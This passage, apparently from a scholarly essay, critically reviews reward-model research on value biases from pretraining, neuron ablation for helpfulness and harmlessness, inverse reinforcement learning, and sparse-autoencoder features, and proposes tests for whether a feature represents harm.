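The group's later study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the source of the difference between "love" and "freedom". It used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). Across 54 wordings of the questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones as answers to questions about the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were moderate but extended to the top of the rankings, where they matter most for training a chatbot. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion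 words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

The underlying language models already had these leanings before preference training. To see whether preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models on a Llama model and a Gemma model with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to largely remove it. A reward model built on Qwen, a third model family, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that developer had used a training method designed to preserve the original language model's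 abilities.

Preference data consist mostly of replies to ordinary requests, so they probably contain little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom. Where the labels provide little guidance, the scores come largely from pretraining, so it is risky to use judges' ratings of consumer chat to infer how a model will score replies on a hospital ward. An unlabelled case still need not get an arbitrary score, because pretraining can lead the model to score one answer consistently higher across dozens of wordings.

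### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the same neurons

A token sweep examines only a network's inputs and outputs. Tanwar and Atanasova looked inside reward models to find out how they represent helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 small models, some on the helpfulness half of the Anthropic data, some on the harmlessness half and some on both. For each model trained on a single half, they averaged every neuron's activation, the number it computes, over that half and picked out the top 10% of neurons.

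About 50% of the neurons in the two groups combined belonged to both. Two random groups drawn from the same layers in the same proportions would overlap by about 30%. Two random tenths of the whole network would overlap by only about 5%, so the selected neurons must cluster in certain layers. The overlap is larger than chance, but it doesn't show that the two qualities share a representation, because a neuron that is highly active on almost any text would be in both groups even if it had nothing to do with either quality.

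Tanwar and Atanasova then set the selected neurons to zero, which is called ablation. In the models trained on harmlessness, this lowered average accuracy on safety tests by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the models trained on helpfulness, ablation lowered helpfulness accuracy by about 7 points and raised safety accuracy by about 5. They conclude that each group of neurons promotes its own objective and suppresses the other.

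Their detailed results could also mean that ablation simply weakened the score. In the models trained on harmlessness, accuracy on XSTest fell from 99% to 71% when refusing was right and rose from 6% to 33% when answering was right. Both figures, and nearly all the others, moved towards the 50% that guessing would give, as one would expect from a weaker score. The rough calculation used earlier for shortcuts suggests the same explanation. The weight on refusing fell from about 3.7 to 0.8, but the weight on being right also fell, from about 0.9 to 0.1. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that scores bunched closer to zero after ablation.

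In the models trained on both halves, they separated the neurons shared by the two groups from those in only one. Ablating the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while ablating either of the other sets lowered them by about 1 point or less. They then copied activations into these models from a model trained on helpfulness and, separately, from one trained on harmlessness. A result of +1 means both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, and −1 means they changed it in opposite directions.

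| Neurons copied | Safety tests | Helpfulness tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Belonging to one group only | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random, for comparison with one group only | 0.000 | 0.019 |

The shared neurons usually pushed the combined model in opposite directions on safety tests, depending on which model their activations came from, but there was no clear effect on helpfulness tests.

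Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the conflict as two incompatible representations competing for the same neurons, but a single property could also produce it. If the network represents something like "gives a full answer", training on helpfulness could attach a positive value to it and training on harmlessness a negative one. The accuracies of the two kinds of model support this. On pairs where the right response refuses a dangerous request, the models trained on harmlessness were right 96% of the time and those trained on helpfulness 0.2%. On ordinary requests, the figures were 16% and 96%. On a set designed to catch superficially helpful responses, they were 74% and 23%. In each case the two figures add up to roughly 100%, as they would if one model ranked responses in the reverse order of the other.

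If that is right, these small models measured a single unintended property, which counted for one quality and against the other, instead of measuring helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Larger models don't necessarily work this way, since GPT-4o did well on both qualities in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

### Rewards recovered from behaviour

Many companies publish a chatbot without its reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested it with a reward they already knew. They used a toxicity classifier as the reward to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs by training a single layer, on top of a frozen language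 model, to score non-toxic outputs from after the training above toxic ones from before it.

The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. They also worked as replacements for the original reward. In the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one.

The smaller model's recovery ran for 60 rounds, each producing a slightly different reward. Eight of these rewards had an F1 score above 0.80. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that are toxic, with the share of toxic sentences that get flagged. Flagging everything would give 0.67 on this balanced test. Yet three of the eight mainly gave toxic sentences strongly negative scores, three mainly gave non-toxic sentences high scores, and two put more weight on precision. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety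 as useful because developers can choose the reward that suits their needs.

The eight rewards may be more alike than they appear. They came from successive rounds of one training run, and the reported differences are in the size of the scores. Suppose one reward gives non-toxic text 10 and toxic text 0, and another gives them 0 and −10. These rewards differ only by a constant and would train the same chatbot, even though the first seems to reward politeness and the second to punish toxicity. So the experiment illustrates that behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward, but it doesn't show that the eight rewards measure different properties.

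The researchers also found that adding toxic words to the sentences made the recovered scores negative, and removing them raised the scores. This is better evidence than accuracy because it shows that the words affect the score. But a reward that penalizes toxicity and one that penalizes only toxic words would both produce these results. A sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it would distinguish the two, as would a cruel sentence in polite language.

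### Readable features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied the method to reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons concerning safety. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which only 64 could be active at once. To find the ones relevant to safety, they compared each feature's total activation on the responses that judges chose, h⁺, with its total on those that judges rejected, h⁻:

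$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then described each of the highest-ranking features, based on texts that activated it, and rated its relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5. On a sample of 500 features, human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

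The top feature, number 1472, had a score of 0.59. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. By the formula, a positive score means that a feature was more active on the *chosen* responses, and 0.59 means at least 3.9 times as active. Unless the published figure leaves out a minus sign, a feature labeled as capturing harmful content was active mostly on the safer responses. Perhaps it is active on refusals because they mention the harm in the request. In any case, we can't tell from the label alone how the feature relates to harm.

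Shi and colleagues address the worry that a feature's meaning may depend on context. They point out that a feature active in both harmless and harmful text contributes little to the contrast, that the rating step removes features with mixed meanings, and that they look for signals across a whole dataset without claiming that a feature has one meaning everywhere. This deals with features that are active on everything, but not with a feature for refusing, which would have a strong contrast and an obvious connection to safety. Anyone using the model on the ward would first need to know whether a feature means the same thing everywhere.

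Truthfulness raises a similar problem. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from features of an existing language model. It lists the ten most prominent features for TruthfulQA, a test whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. Four directly concern whether a statement is correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". Others concern joking and summarising, and one represents negation or disagreement. The negation feature would help on TruthfulQA, where the truthful answer often denies a misconception, but it would mislead a model on questions where the truthful answer is yes.

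*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a built-in sparse autoencoder, which lets developers trace a score back to a small number of features. Tracing a score this way does not establish what those features represent outside the training data.

### From a feature to what it represents

Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 training pairs, the less harmful response is also the one that refuses. A feature that detects only refusal will separate the responses correctly in 95% of pairs, so that accuracy is no reason to call a feature a harm feature. Only the other 50 pairs can distinguish a harm feature from a refusal feature, and a search for features with a strong contrast between the responses gives those pairs little weight.

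Researchers could instead write texts in which harm and its usual companions come apart. The table shows when three candidate features should be active.

| Response | Harm | Alarming words | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains how to kill a Linux process | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Recommends ten times the safe dose in gentle language | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Declines to give burglary tips, without naming the crime | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
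| Declines to tell the nurse the dose, and the patient suffers | Active only if withheld help counts | Inactive | Active |

A feature that matched the "harm" column on many such texts would be a serious candidate for representing harm. The case would be stronger if the feature were also active in settings that share few words or topics, such as a libel, an overdose and the deletion of a firm's only records.

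The feature's activity isn't enough evidence, because a network can compute something without using it. Researchers would also have to change the feature and check the effect on the score. Turning it down should raise the score of the gentle overdose response and leave the score of the Linux explanation unchanged. Both results should hold in each setting, and the increase should be larger than any caused by turning down random features of similar strength. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake a general weakening of the score for evidence about harm, as may have happened in the ablation experiments.

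The hardest alternative to rule out is that the feature represents "the judge would call this harmful", because this matches actual harm whenever judges are right. Telling the two apart requires examples of harm that judges tend to miss, such as a confidently stated but wrong dose that a pharmacist would notice and a crowdworker would not. The network must also be able to detect the error. If it lacks information about the correct dose, the feature may stay inactive even if it does represent harm.

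Failing to find a single harm feature wouldn't show that the score tracks different properties in different contexts, because the network might combine many features into a score that tracks harm in all of them. If one set of features determined the score in medicine and an unrelated set determined it in fiction, that would be some evidence that the score tracks different properties in the two contexts. But the resulting verdicts would also have to be ones that no single standard of harm could explain.

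Inspection could add most to the evidence from labels in the case in the table's last row. Suppose researchers found that a feature passed every other test but stayed inactive when the nurse did not get her answer. Someone who thinks that the network's mechanism fixes its content could conclude that the model scores harmful content but not withheld help. An externalist could accept the same finding and call the feature's inactivity a mistake, if the judges use "harmful" to include a missing dose.
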